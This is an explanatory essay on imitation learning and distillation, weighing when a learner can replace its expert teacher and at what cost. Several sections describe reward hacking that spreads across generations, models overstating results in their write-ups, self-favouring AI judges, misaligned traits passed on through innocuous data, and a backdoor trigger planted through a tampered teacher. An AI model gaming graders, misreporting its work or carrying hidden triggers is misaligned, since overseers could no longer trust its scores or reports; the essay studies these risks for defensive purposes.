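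A teacher that recovers well may still give labels the pupil can't use. Zhang's system checks for this while it collects corrections. After the teacher fixes a problem, such as a missed grasp, the pupil takes over with its weights frozen. It has 60 actions to make progress, and that progress must last for another 10 actions. If the pupil fails, the simulator returns to the point where the teacher stopped, and the teacher demonstrates more of the task. Passing shows only that the pupil can continue for a short while, so it may still fail to finish the task.

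Checking only whether a teacher completes the task doesn't show how many of its actions are worth copying, because even a successful correction can contain many that aren't. A separate program graded every action in the 27 corrections that Zhang accepted in the main experiment, and only 2,095 of the 3,974 actions went into the training data. The others were detours, failed adjustments or fragments too short to use.

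A pilot can still mislead if its pupils differ too much from the real one. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, the ranking of the teachers reversed when the pupil changed. The ranking can also change during training, so a long run needs a second pilot partway through. Informativeness and average log probability take less compute to measure and can shorten a list of candidates, but relying on them has led to the wrong teacher too often for them to replace a pilot.

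### A test before every promotion

When a pupil replaces its teacher repeatedly, a full pilot before each promotion would be too slow. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied a quick automatic test for this case in *When Should the Teacher Move?* Their pupil was Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was an earlier copy of the same model. The pupil wrote four answers to each question. The teacher then scored every token in an answer after reading another of the pupil's answers that had succeeded or, if there was none, any other available feedback. Because of this extra information, the teacher could still teach the pupil something right after a promotion, when their weights were identical.

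Guo and colleagues first compared fixed schedules for copying the pupil into the teacher, using multiple-choice chemistry questions and runs of up to 100 training steps. Copying every 50 steps gave the best accuracy, 0.755, compared with 0.697 when the teacher never changed. Intervals of 3 to 20 steps gave between 0.596 and 0.673. Copying every second step ended at 0.225, after the average answer jumped from about 2,600 tokens to 6,700 between steps 87 and 88. With copying at every step, the pupil's answers grew so long that the researchers stopped the run after 16 steps.

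Guo and colleagues then trained the pupil for 300 steps with the best schedule. Accuracy reached 0.744 at step 187, fell to zero at step 189 and never recovered, as the pupil produced only repetitive text. They trace the collapse to the promotion at step 150, when the pupil was unusually uncertain about its next tokens. In their account, that promotion turned a temporarily disturbed pupil into the teacher, and later promotions copied a pupil that was already broken. The timing fits this explanation, but they didn't rerun the training without that promotion.

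The 100-step comparison was very unlikely to reveal the danger, since it included only one promotion before its last step. The schedule was also the best of eleven that finished, each tried once, so part of its lead may have been luck. The collapse was consistent, happening in all three chemistry runs, between steps 189 and 230, and in all three biology runs, between steps 120 and 170.

Their alternative, consolidation-gated teacher refresh, checks every five steps whether the pupil is ready. It copies the pupil into the teacher only if three conditions hold:

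- At least 30 steps have passed since the last promotion.
- The average training reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last promotion. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The longest answer over those steps is less than 3.2 times the average length. A few very long answers can be an early sign of trouble.

On chemistry, this test allowed three promotions, at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the third promotion was 0.844, so a fourth required a reward above 0.894. The pupil never reached that, so the teacher stayed the same for the remaining 170 steps. Over those steps, the pupil's accuracy on test questions still rose from 0.752 to a final 0.806.

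Guo and colleagues ran the same comparison on three other tasks without changing any threshold. They also tried moving the teacher's weights 4% of the way towards the pupil's at every step, which avoids sudden changes but gradually passes the pupil's errors to the teacher. The table gives the final accuracy after 300 steps.

| Task | Copy every 50 steps | Move 4% every step | Copy after a test |
|---|---|---|---|
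| Chemistry | 0.000 | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Biology | 0.000 | 0.471 | 0.485 |
| Physics | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.703 |
| Tool use | 0.467 | 0.481 | 0.536 |

The tested promotions came out ahead on every task, though the lead on biology is small and based on only 50 test questions. The pupil also benefited from having its teacher replaced. Chemistry accuracy ended at 0.725 with the original teacher throughout, and at 0.765 with the teacher from step 100 of the fixed schedule, frozen from then on. Each of these controls was run only once.

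Removing one condition at a time shows what each contributed on chemistry.

| Conditions | Promotions | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| No minimum wait | 12 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
| No limit on long answers | 4 | 0.792 | 0.771 |
| No reward gain required | 6 | 0.781 | 0.000 |

The reward condition was the only one whose removal caused a collapse, which came at step 218. Yet that run's peak accuracy was close to that of the other runs, so a developer who looked only at the peak would have missed the failure.

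With all the conditions in place, none of the six runs (three on chemistry and three on biology) collapsed. Guo and colleagues note that this does not guarantee stability. Even if the risk of collapse were 39% per run, all six runs would avoid it about 5% of the time.

The reward condition is also weak, because a pupil can meet it by chance. Five steps supply 320 answers, so the average reward has a standard error of about 0.02, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.03. A pupil that hasn't improved would therefore pass a single check about 6% of the time, and the program checks repeatedly. A lucky pass does make the next promotion harder, because the program records the inflated reward as the new reference.

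The test also depends entirely on the training reward, which comes from questions the pupil is practising on. The pupil went through the 450 biology training questions more than ten times in 300 steps, so some of the gain in reward could be memorization. A reward that measures the wrong thing would also let a worse pupil pass the test. Reserving some questions for the promotion test alone would reduce the effect of memorization but would not correct a faulty reward.

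Finally, the conditions measure the pupil's performance but don't test its teaching. This gap is smaller here than in most promotions because the new teacher is a recent copy of the model it will teach. A learner that replaces a human, a planner or an unrelated model lacks that advantage and would still need the pilot.

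## What goes wrong if the new teacher was never verified?

Making the learner the teacher is justified by the claim that it outperforms the expert, but often nobody has measured the expert's performance. Behaviour cloning needs only the expert's actions, so a developer can record hundreds of demonstrations without counting how often the expert succeeds. If the developer discards the failed ones, the expert appears to succeed 100% of the time. Theorists often skip the measurement too. Weihs and colleagues, for example, assume "for simplicity" that the teacher acts as well as possible given what it can see.

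Published test scores don't always show whether a learner outperforms its expert. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people. A learner can therefore have the top score on a benchmark and still be worse than the person it learned from.

A few test runs of the expert don't help much either. Suppose the learner succeeds in 85 of 100 runs and the expert in 16 of 20. The learner leads by 5 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, mostly because the expert had only 20 runs.

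### A wrong score becomes a training target

A learner can also earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the program that grades it, as the game-playing policy described earlier did. A developer can fix the grader and retrain the policy before it becomes a teacher. After that, its labels contain the exploit, and a pupil that learns by pure imitation copies them without using the grader, so fixing the grader would not remove the exploit from the pupil.

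If each generation copies only the attempts that the grader passed, a trick that fools the grader will spread. Suppose an expert succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The learner does equally well in three quarters of its attempts, but in the remaining quarter it uses a trick that always fools the grader. Its measured score is 0.75 × 80% + 25% = 85%, so it appears to beat the expert. The odds of using the trick then grow by a factor of 1.25 per generation, because the trick always passes and honest attempts pass 80% of the time.

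| Generation | Attempts that use the trick | Measured score | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted learner | 25% | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth pupil | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Tenth pupil | 76% | 95% | 19% |

Every generation scores higher than the last, so a promotion test that uses the same grader would favour each new teacher.

An experiment shows that a single distillation step can leave a pupil's score far above its ability. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji used distillation to pass knowledge of a specific benchmark to a pupil, a two-layer language model, through training that looked legitimate. The pupil scored up to 75% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without gaining any real ability to reason. The researchers warn that developers could do the same by accident. The pupil's score was as misleading as that of an agent that tricks its grader, though the experiment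 didn't test such an agent as a teacher.

### The learner as its own judge

If there is no grader, the learner can grade itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and training rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. If 14 answers were "12", ten were "15" and the other eight were all different, each "12" earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned nothing, whether or not 12 was right. The updated model's most common answers then determined the rewards on the next problems, so in effect the learner became its own new teacher at every step.

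The early results were surprisingly good. The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on competitions that were not in any of them. With each set, the model's accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level. With two of the sets, it roughly matched the peak that ordinary reinforcement learning reached using the correct answers.

With the third and largest set, 17,398 difficult problems, it reached about 75% of the final result of training on correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The self-assigned reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random tokens and ending with the same final answer on almost every problem. This strategy earns the highest possible reward under the majority rule, because identical answers always match the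 majority. Unlike the self-judging models described earlier, which stopped improving after a few rounds, this one lost its earlier gains.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They set aside 1% of the training problems with their correct answers, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on those peaked. This kept the model close to its best performance on the other tests too.
- They took the majority votes from the starting model once and never updated them. Training became stable, with about the same accuracy as before the collapse.
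- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse long enough for three passes through the data.

The second remedy amounts to keeping the old teacher. The pupil can no longer increase its reward by changing the votes, so it can do so only by matching answers from another source.

A language model can also judge answers by reading them, but it tends to favour its own, so it could approve itself as the teacher while a human expert was still better. Models' reports on their own work are no more reliable. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), models trying to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from one invented by humans, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

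*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures models' bias towards their own answers on medical questions by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including models whose answers seldom came first. Removing the written grading criteria didn't weaken the bias, and revealing who had written each answer changed it by only about 8%, so anonymous grading offers little protection. The models also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own, so a model from the learner's family is a poor choice of independent judge.

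A more capable judge isn't necessarily fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference bias and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Some of this bias may arise simply because a model that gets a problem wrong will often approve the wrong answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each judge with models of similar ability. On competition mathematics, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. But on a broad multiple-choice test, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

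Both causes allow a bad teacher to be accepted, but they need different remedies. An unrelated judge of equal ability can remove a model's preference for its own work, but it would miss the mistakes that neither model can detect. Finding those requires correct answers or a judge that is more capable at the task.

### Getting closer to the teacher and further from the truth

A pupil can learn the wrong things even from a good teacher. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call it "teacher hacking" when a pupil keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the behaviour that the teacher only approximates. They note that most work on distillation treats a faithful copy of the teacher as the final goal, which leaves no way to notice teacher hacking.

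Training can move a pupil closer to its teacher but further from the right answer, and this happens most easily when the pupil starts out better than the teacher. Suppose the right probability for some action is 50%, the pupil gives it 55% and the teacher gives it 70%. If training moves the pupil to 60%, its distance from the teacher shrinks from 15 points to 10, but its distance from the right value doubles from 5 to 10. A pupil that has overtaken its teacher faces this risk whether the teacher is the original expert or a promoted learner.

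To measure the effect, Tiapkin and colleagues needed to know the right behaviour exactly, so they let one language model define it:

1. An "oracle" model wrote responses to prompts, such as summaries of news articles. Its probabilities counted as the truth.
2. A teacher model trained on the oracle's responses and became an imperfect copy.
3. A smaller pupil trained on the teacher's probabilities, without any contact with the oracle.
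4. The researchers tracked the pupil's distance from the teacher and, separately, from the oracle.

When the pupil trained for up to 50 passes over one fixed set of responses, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. A real project has no oracle, so its developers could measure only the distance from the teacher, and the pupil would seem to be improving steadily.

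The problem did not occur when the teacher or the pupil wrote new responses throughout training. On-policy distillation works this way, so it is partly protected. With a fixed set of responses, stopping after one to three passes was enough to avoid the problem. For a given number of responses, many different prompts with one response each worked better than fewer prompts with several. Writing two or three responses to every prompt also helped, but it made the data set larger.

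Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign of teacher hacking that can be detected without an oracle. They plotted the pupil's distance from the teacher against training time on logarithmic scales. The distance fell along a straight line when the pupil trained on new responses, but with fixed responses it deviated from that line when teacher hacking began.

New responses keep the pupil from overfitting to a small sample of the teacher's errors, but they don't correct the teacher, so a pupil that copies it perfectly will repeat its errors. Overfitting also explains why fixed responses did harm here when fixed votes helped Shafayat and colleagues. The votes kept the target from changing, whereas the fixed responses gave the pupil too few examples of it. The safest combination is an unchanging teacher and plenty of new examples.

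Some developers give up part of this protection to save computation by collecting the pupil's answers and the teacher's scores once and reusing them throughout training. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that any errors in those scores then persist. To counter this, it gives more weight to the answers that look most useful, using problems the teacher solved as a reference, and raises accuracy by up to 2.7 points.

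Close agreement with the teacher doesn't prove that training went well. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the run that solved the most tasks (53.9%) ended with the lowest agreement between teacher and pupil, at 57.3%, while the other runs ended between 62.5% and 78.1%. The comparison isn't fair, because the best run also used three times as much text from the teacher.

### Rare cases that disappear

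If each generation learns only from the previous one, sampling errors also add up. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse", and rare cases usually disappear first.

Suppose one example in 1,000 shows how to deal with a blocked road, and each generation trains on 1,000 examples from the previous one. The next set has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such example, and once it is missing, no later teacher can demonstrate it. Even if each pupil perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its data, the chance that the example has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. The loss would barely change the average score, since a situation that comes up once in 1,000 runs can lower the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

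Some of the methods that help a learner outperform its expert also speed up this loss. A low temperature removes random blunders, but within one generation, a policy that always takes its most likely action also drops a good alternative that the expert chose 30% of the time. Filtering for success leaves fewer examples of hard cases, because attempts at them fail more often.

In robotics and games, a pupil that acts for itself will encounter some of the situations that have dropped out of the data. A pupil learning to drive, for example, will sometimes reach a blocked road. But it then needs a label from a teacher that may never have seen one.

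The standard reply is that collapse isn't inevitable. Shafayat and colleagues list several remedies from earlier research, including mixing in other data and reliable verification. Mixing works in the example above if the original 1,000 examples stay in every training set, because the blocked road then never disappears completely from the data. DAgger already does this by adding new pairs to all the old ones, so a developer who promotes the learner should keep the expert's labels.

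Verification stops wrong answers from entering the next generation's data, but it can only filter the attempts that the teacher still makes, so it can't restore a solution that no teacher produces any more. Most of this research concerns models that train directly on generated data. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far the findings apply to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its answers.

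### Traits that the score does not measure

A learner may have picked up habits that have nothing to do with its task. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher can pass on such habits through examples that contain no trace of them. They call this subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained another copy of the same model on the lists. That copy chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

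Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. Training on code with security flaws had made one teacher give hostile and dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues had it solve school mathematics problems and kept only solutions with correct answers and no sign of bad intent. The pupil trained on these solutions still gave harmful answers to about 8% of neutral questions, some of them endorsing murder, compared with less than 1% for pupils of normal teachers. Keeping only successful attempts, which is effective at removing a teacher's mistakes, did not remove this trait.

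In an earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) warn that a teacher that games its rewards might pass on that tendency, even through reasoning that looks harmless. They had not tested that case.

Their proof of why this happens assumes that teacher and pupil start from the same weights. In outline:

1. The teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ.
2. On any input, even an unrelated one, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects that output.
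3. The pupil takes a small step to match the new output. With a squared-error penalty and step size η, its weights change by η · JᵀJΔ.
4. The overlap between the two changes is Δ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · |JΔ|², which can't be negative.

So the pupil never moves against the teacher's change, and it nearly always moves partly along with it. Suppose the teacher's first weight, which controls its preference for owls, has increased by 0.2 and a second weight by 0.1. For an input unrelated to owls, the output depends equally on both weights, so J = (1, 1) and the output rises by 0.3. With η = 0.5, training on that input raises both of the pupil's weights by 0.15, which is three quarters of the teacher's change in the owl weight. The proof covers a single small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

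If the pupil and teacher start from different weights, the same weight may control something different in each. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between two open models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction.

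Later experiments found that teacher and pupil do not strictly need the same starting model, but that without it the effect is usually tiny. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained many small models on number lists and compared them with control models whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and pupil had the same starting model, 97% of the pupils showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% still exceeded every control, but typically by less than 1 point.

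On-policy distillation also transmits preferences. In Tang and colleagues' version, the pupil wrote ordinary text that didn't mention the animal, and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each token. Leaving animal names out of those probabilities sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when the teacher and pupil were the same model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights. The effect peaked at a medium add-on size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One pupil named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the instructions it had trained with, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before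 training. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a small model even when they trained all its weights. The effect remains a risk for a developer who uses LoRA and keeps the same instructions throughout.

The same channel can carry useful skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. A pupil with the same starting model trained on those answers and became better at counting letters. A pupil from another model family gained nothing, with 9.5% accuracy compared with 9.3% for its control.

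The most reliable teachers in the experiments described earlier were improved descendants of the pupil and therefore shared a starting model with it. Unwanted traits also spread most easily between such models, so promoting this kind of teacher increases the risk of passing them on.

### Nothing left to disagree

Developers usually discover a policy's errors because something contradicts them. While the expert is still labelling, its labels provide these contradictions without extra work. Suppose the learner and the expert are each wrong in 10% of states, and their errors are unrelated. The expert will then be right in 90% of the states where the learner is wrong, so comparing the two exposes 90% of the learner's errors.

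After the promotion, the only policy left to compare the learner with may be a pupil that copies it. If the pupil repeats the learner's action in 98% of the states where the learner is wrong, comparing the two exposes at most 1 error in 50. Their close agreement looks like success, and further on-policy distillation won't correct the shared errors because it changes nothing where the two agree.

More generations don't help, because they all descend from the same teacher and tend to share its blind spots. An error can also get worse before anyone notices. In the experiment with a promotion every 50 steps, later promotions copied a pupil that was already broken. By the time someone notices the error, a human expert may have moved on to other work. The expert's old recordings show the states that the expert visited, but the new policies may reach different ones.

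### What to keep after a promotion

The simplest safeguard is to keep the old teacher and occasionally compare it with the new one. For a neural network, this means storing a copy of its weights. However, a comparison only finds disagreements, and a better teacher should disagree with a worse one. If the two differ in ten states out of 100 and the new teacher is right in seven of them, the comparison doesn't show which three need correcting. To find those, somebody has to try both actions and see what happens, or ask a third party that knows the answer.

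Retraining the pupil under the old teacher would probably remove the good changes along with the bad ones, since the improved language models lost their gains when they trained under an earlier version. Developers should keep earlier versions of the pupil so that they can return to the last sound one and continue from there.

A second safeguard is an audit, in which the expert labels a random sample of the states the new policies visit. The sample needs about 3/r labels to have a 95% chance of catching at least one example of an error that affects a share r of the states. That is 300 labels for an error in 1% of states and 3,000 for one in 0.1%. A small audit therefore finds common errors but misses most rare ones, unless the developer samples unusual states, such as those off the delivery robot's route.

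The expert's own mistakes complicate the audit. If the expert mislabels 5% of states and the learner is wrong on 1%, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 false alarms and only about three real errors. A second opinion on the disputed states would remove most of the false alarms, if it comes from someone who doesn't make the same mistakes as the expert. The audit also can't prove that the learner is better than the expert, because every improvement on the expert is counted as an error.

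An outside signal avoids that problem because it measures success directly. For a programming model, it could be hidden tests that are not used in training. The 174 problems in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment worked well for this purpose, but the collapse was enormous, and detecting a small decline would take many more problems. If developers keep using the same tests to decide promotions, the tests gradually become a target, so developers would have to replace them regularly or reserve some for occasional use.

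These checks are unlikely to find a trait that lies outside the task. The mathematics solutions that passed on harmful behaviour were correct, so an expert or a grader would have approved them. Testing the pupil on unrelated questions would have exposed that trait, but some traits stay hidden even then. Song and Zheng describe an attack in which a tampered teacher trained a clean pupil on prompts that contained a secret trigger. The pupil learned to behave harmfully when the trigger appeared, but it also became better at refusing ordinary harmful requests, so its score on a standard safety test would have improved.

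A pupil that started from a different model would be less exposed to subliminal learning, but it would lose the close relationship to its teacher that made the descendants such effective teachers. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety checks may need to examine where models and their training data come from, as well as how the models behave. When learners are repeatedly promoted to teacher, that means recording which model taught which and on what data, so the developer can find every pupil descended from a teacher that turns out to be faulty.

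## How much would promoting the learner save?

Promotion saves nothing if the learner already beats the expert and nobody plans to train anything else, because the developer can stop buying labels and deploy the learner. It saves something only when more training follows, whether for other learners, related tasks or further generations.

Stopping at the right moment can save many labels by itself. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) used DAgger to train a network that balances a simulated double pendulum. On average, the learner reached expert level (at least 95% of the expert's reward) after 642 to 3,433 labels, depending on the size of the initial recording. DAgger kept labelling for the rest of a fixed number of steps and collected about 15,500 labels in total, at least 78% of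 them after the learner had reached expert level. The extra training had some benefit, since the learner's best reward averaged 109% of the expert's. But to know when to stop, the researchers had to run 100 test episodes after every training episode, which is practical only in a simulator.

### The cost account

If more training does follow, the expected cost with a promotion is

total = n_E · c_E + test + n_L · c_L + p · R

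Here n_E is the number of expert labels bought before the promotion, at a price of c_E each. The learner then supplies n_L labels at c_L each. The last term is the chance p of a wrong promotion times the cost R of repairing the damage.

Suppose a project needs 100,000 labels and the expert charges $0.50 for each, or $50,000 in total. The learner overtakes the expert after 20,000 labels, and its own labels cost half a cent each. Testing whether it has overtaken the expert takes 1,800 episodes at $5 each, which is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 80%. These prices are illustrative.

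| Item | Expert throughout | Learner promoted |
|---|---|---|
| First 20,000 labels, from the expert | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Test | – | $9,000 |
| Other 80,000 labels | $40,000 | $400 |
| Total | $50,000 | $19,400 |

The developer saves $30,600, not counting the risk of a wrong promotion. Making the learner's labels even cheaper would hardly matter, since they account for only 2% of the total cost. Most of the money goes to the expert's early labels and the test.

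Each label the learner supplies saves $0.495, so the $9,000 test pays for itself only if more than about 18,000 labels are still needed ($9,000 / $0.495).

| Comparison | Episodes | Cost | Labels that must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 80%, separate runs | 1,800 | $9,000 | 18,200 |
| 85% against 80%, same scenes, 10% disagreement | 600 | $3,000 | 6,100 |
| 90% against 80%, separate runs | 400 | $2,000 | 4,000 |

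The test covers only the two policies' scores. A pilot test of their teaching costs extra, mainly because the expert has to teach half of the pupils. With three pupils per teacher and 5,000 labels per pupil, the expert's labels cost $7,500 and the learner's $75. The total rises to about $27,000, and the promotion saves money only if at least about 33,500 labels are still needed. These figures leave out the pupils' test runs, but the developer can recover part of the cost by reusing the expert's pilot labels in the main training.

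The risk term depends mostly on how late the developer notices a mistake. If the developer only has to discard the learner's 80,000 labels and buy replacements from the expert, R is $40,000. A 5% chance of a wrong promotion then adds $2,000 to the expected cost, and promotion is cheaper on average as long as that chance is below 77%. If the faulty pupils have already been deployed or have taught others, the repair could cost $200,000, and the limit drops to 15%.

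The same reasoning applies to whether to test at all. Skipping the test saves $9,000, so if a repair costs $40,000, the test is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a wrong promotion by more than 22.5 percentage points. If a repair costs $200,000, the threshold is 4.5 points.

Every later pupil can train on the labels the expert has already supplied, so a second pupil needs new labels only for states that the first one didn't visit.

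### Asking the expert less often

The example assumes that DAgger needs a label for every state the learner visits. Many of those states are near-duplicates, so the developer can save money by leaving them unlabeled.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues use distance to decide which states need a label. After the first round of cloning, the learner performs the task, and the program measures how far each visited state is from its fifth-nearest labelled state. It sets a threshold that about 93% of these distances exceed (95% in one task). In later rounds, it requests labels only for states beyond the threshold. Nearly every state qualifies at first, but fewer do as more of the states near those the learner visits are labelled. The threshold must stay fixed, because recalculating it for each new learner would keep the share of states queried roughly constant.

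They compared this method with DAgger on three simulated robots. The last column applies each task's average saving to the $50,000 project.

| Task | DAgger's labels | Labels with selective queries | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | about 15,500 | 254–866 | $1,700 |
| Pushing an object | 2,000 | 398–761 | $14,150 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 10,200 | 2,578–5,760 | $18,350 |

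Even at its smallest saving, selective querying makes the project slightly cheaper than the $19,400 it would cost with promotion, and it needs neither a promotion test nor a new teacher. It also weakens the case for promoting the learner later. In the pushing example, the whole project would need about 28,000 labels, so only 8,000 would remain after the first 20,000, and promotion would save too little on those to cover the $9,000 test.

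These figures overstate the savings from selective querying in two ways. They leave out the initial recordings of 1,000 to 20,000 expert actions, which both methods needed. Including the largest recording for the pendulum, DAgger used about 25,500 labels and selective querying 10,800, a saving of 58% instead of 95%. The figures also include all the labels DAgger requested after its learner had reached expert level. Counting only the labels needed to reach that level, selective querying saved between 18% and 54% on the hopping robot, depending on the recording. That robot's expert usually fell after a few hops, so its recordings mixed good and bad behaviour, and a state's distance from them poorly predicted whether the learner needed help.

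The method also relies on a meaningful distance between states. The simulated robots' states consisted of 9 to 23 numbers. Two camera images can differ in most of their pixels and still require the same action, so a robot with a camera would need another way to measure novelty.

### People

Replacing a human expert saves the most per label, because a person tires and doesn't get faster over the rounds, while a trained network answers almost at once. But projects with human experts are often too small to justify a thorough test of whether the learner has overtaken the expert. In the kart experiment described earlier, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels. If it had also overtaken the expert by then, a developer planning 20 rounds would have avoided buying the last 5,000 labels. That would have saved $2,500 at the example's prices, much less than the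 test would have cost.

Half of the test's episodes also take up the expert's time. A developer who kept every recording, including the expert's failures, may already have these episodes. If the recordings start from the same range of situations as the learner's test runs, only the other 900 episodes have to be run. They cost $4,500, so the test pays for itself if at least about 9,100 labels are still needed.

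### Solvers

A solver needs computing time to produce labels, and the developer can often reduce that time by accepting slightly worse answers. As it runs, the solver tracks the best solution it has found and a bound that no solution can beat. If the best schedule so far costs 102 and no schedule can cost less than 100, the gap is 2/102, or just under 2%. The solver may already have found the best schedule at that point and spend the rest of its time proving that no better one exists.

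Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, tested this on assigning arriving patients to physicians. When they let the solver stop at a 2% optimality gap, the solutions were about as good as with near-optimal labels and took roughly half the computation. If the label price in the example were halved, labelling without promotion would cost $25,000. Promotion would still be cheaper, at $14,400, but the test would pay for itself only if at least about 36,700 labels remained to be collected.

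They also found that imitating some solvers doesn't require DAgger's repeated queries. DAgger clearly helped only when the solver knew future arrivals that the learner couldn't see. When the solver didn't know them either, a single round of cloning worked well, so there were no later labels for the learner to provide in the solver's place.

Promoting the learner would be more attractive if the expert were a solver that takes minutes per decision, since a trained network can decide in milliseconds. But this would save time only if the learner's labels were as useful as the solver's.

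### Planners and search programs

A planner that simulates many possible futures also takes much longer to choose an action than a network trained to imitate it. Balakrishna and colleagues measured this difference in seconds, using a planner that kept improving during training.

| Task and measurement | Planner | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reaching, evaluation | 24.77 | 0.29 |
| Simulated pushing, evaluation | 57.77 | 1.13 |
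| Surgical robot with one arm, choosing actions | 0.78 | 0.036 |
| Surgical robot with one arm, whole run | 8.43 | 5.54 |
| Surgical robot with two arms, choosing actions | 0.88 | 0.038 |
| Surgical robot with two arms, whole run | 12.97 | 8.87 |

The paper's headline result, a speed-up of up to 80 times in policy evaluation, comes from the reaching task. On the real robot, the learner chose its actions more than 20 times as fast, but the whole run was only about 1.5 times as fast because the robot accepted commands only at a limited rate.

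These savings are in acting, and they came without promoting the learner. The learner performed the runs that produced the training states, which saved the planner time, but the planner still had to label every visited state. It did so after each run, so several computers could share the work. Promoting the learner would spare the planner this labeling too. But the learner's performance only tracked the planner's, so later learners would have lost the benefit of a teacher that was still improving.

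In Go, a copy that takes little compute can be much weaker than its expert. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, cite Elo ratings of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network alone and 5,185 for the same network with search. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of 10 to 1, so a 2,130-point lead means odds of about 200,000 to 1. Liu and Wang put top human professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800. Ratings from different groups of players are only roughly comparable, but the program appears to be far stronger than any professional when it uses search and weaker than the best professionals when it doesn't.

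Replacing the search with the network would therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for each label, but it would also remove most of the teacher's strength. With 1,600 simulations per move, as in AlphaGo Zero's promotion matches, the search runs the network up to 1,600 times per label, while the network alone needs a single pass. The change could save a lot of compute overall. According to Liu and Wang, AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games with search and only 64 to train its network. But expert iteration needs the search to improve each new network.

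Another way to avoid the computation that search requires is to learn directly from the results of games. Liu and Wang trained a network this way on seven graphics cards over five months. It reached an estimated rating of 2,000 to 2,100 against human players online, close to the roughly 2,200 of the original AlphaGo's network without search. Their network was still improving when they tested it, but it was about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network, which had learned from search.

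### Large models

When one language model teaches another, the bill has three parts. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, express it as

computation ≈ 3 · F_pupil · D + F_teacher · D + 3 · F_teacher · D_T

F is the computation needed to pass one token through a model, and it grows roughly with the model's size. D is the number of tokens the pupil trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term covers the pupil's training, the second covers the teacher's scoring of the pupil's tokens, and the third covers the teacher's training. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as passing it through the model, because the program also has to work out how to change each weight.

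Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters teaches one with 1 billion, and both train on the same number of tokens. If a forward pass of the pupil over those tokens takes 1 unit of compute, training the pupil takes 3 units, scoring the tokens with the teacher takes 7, and training the teacher takes 21. A trained 1-billion-parameter learner could score the tokens for 1 unit. Promoting it would therefore cut the compute for each further pupil from 10 units to 4. That saves 60%, less than the sevenfold reduction in scoring, because training the pupil still takes 3 units. On-policy distillation saves a somewhat smaller percentage, because the pupil also has to write the answers, whichever model scores them.

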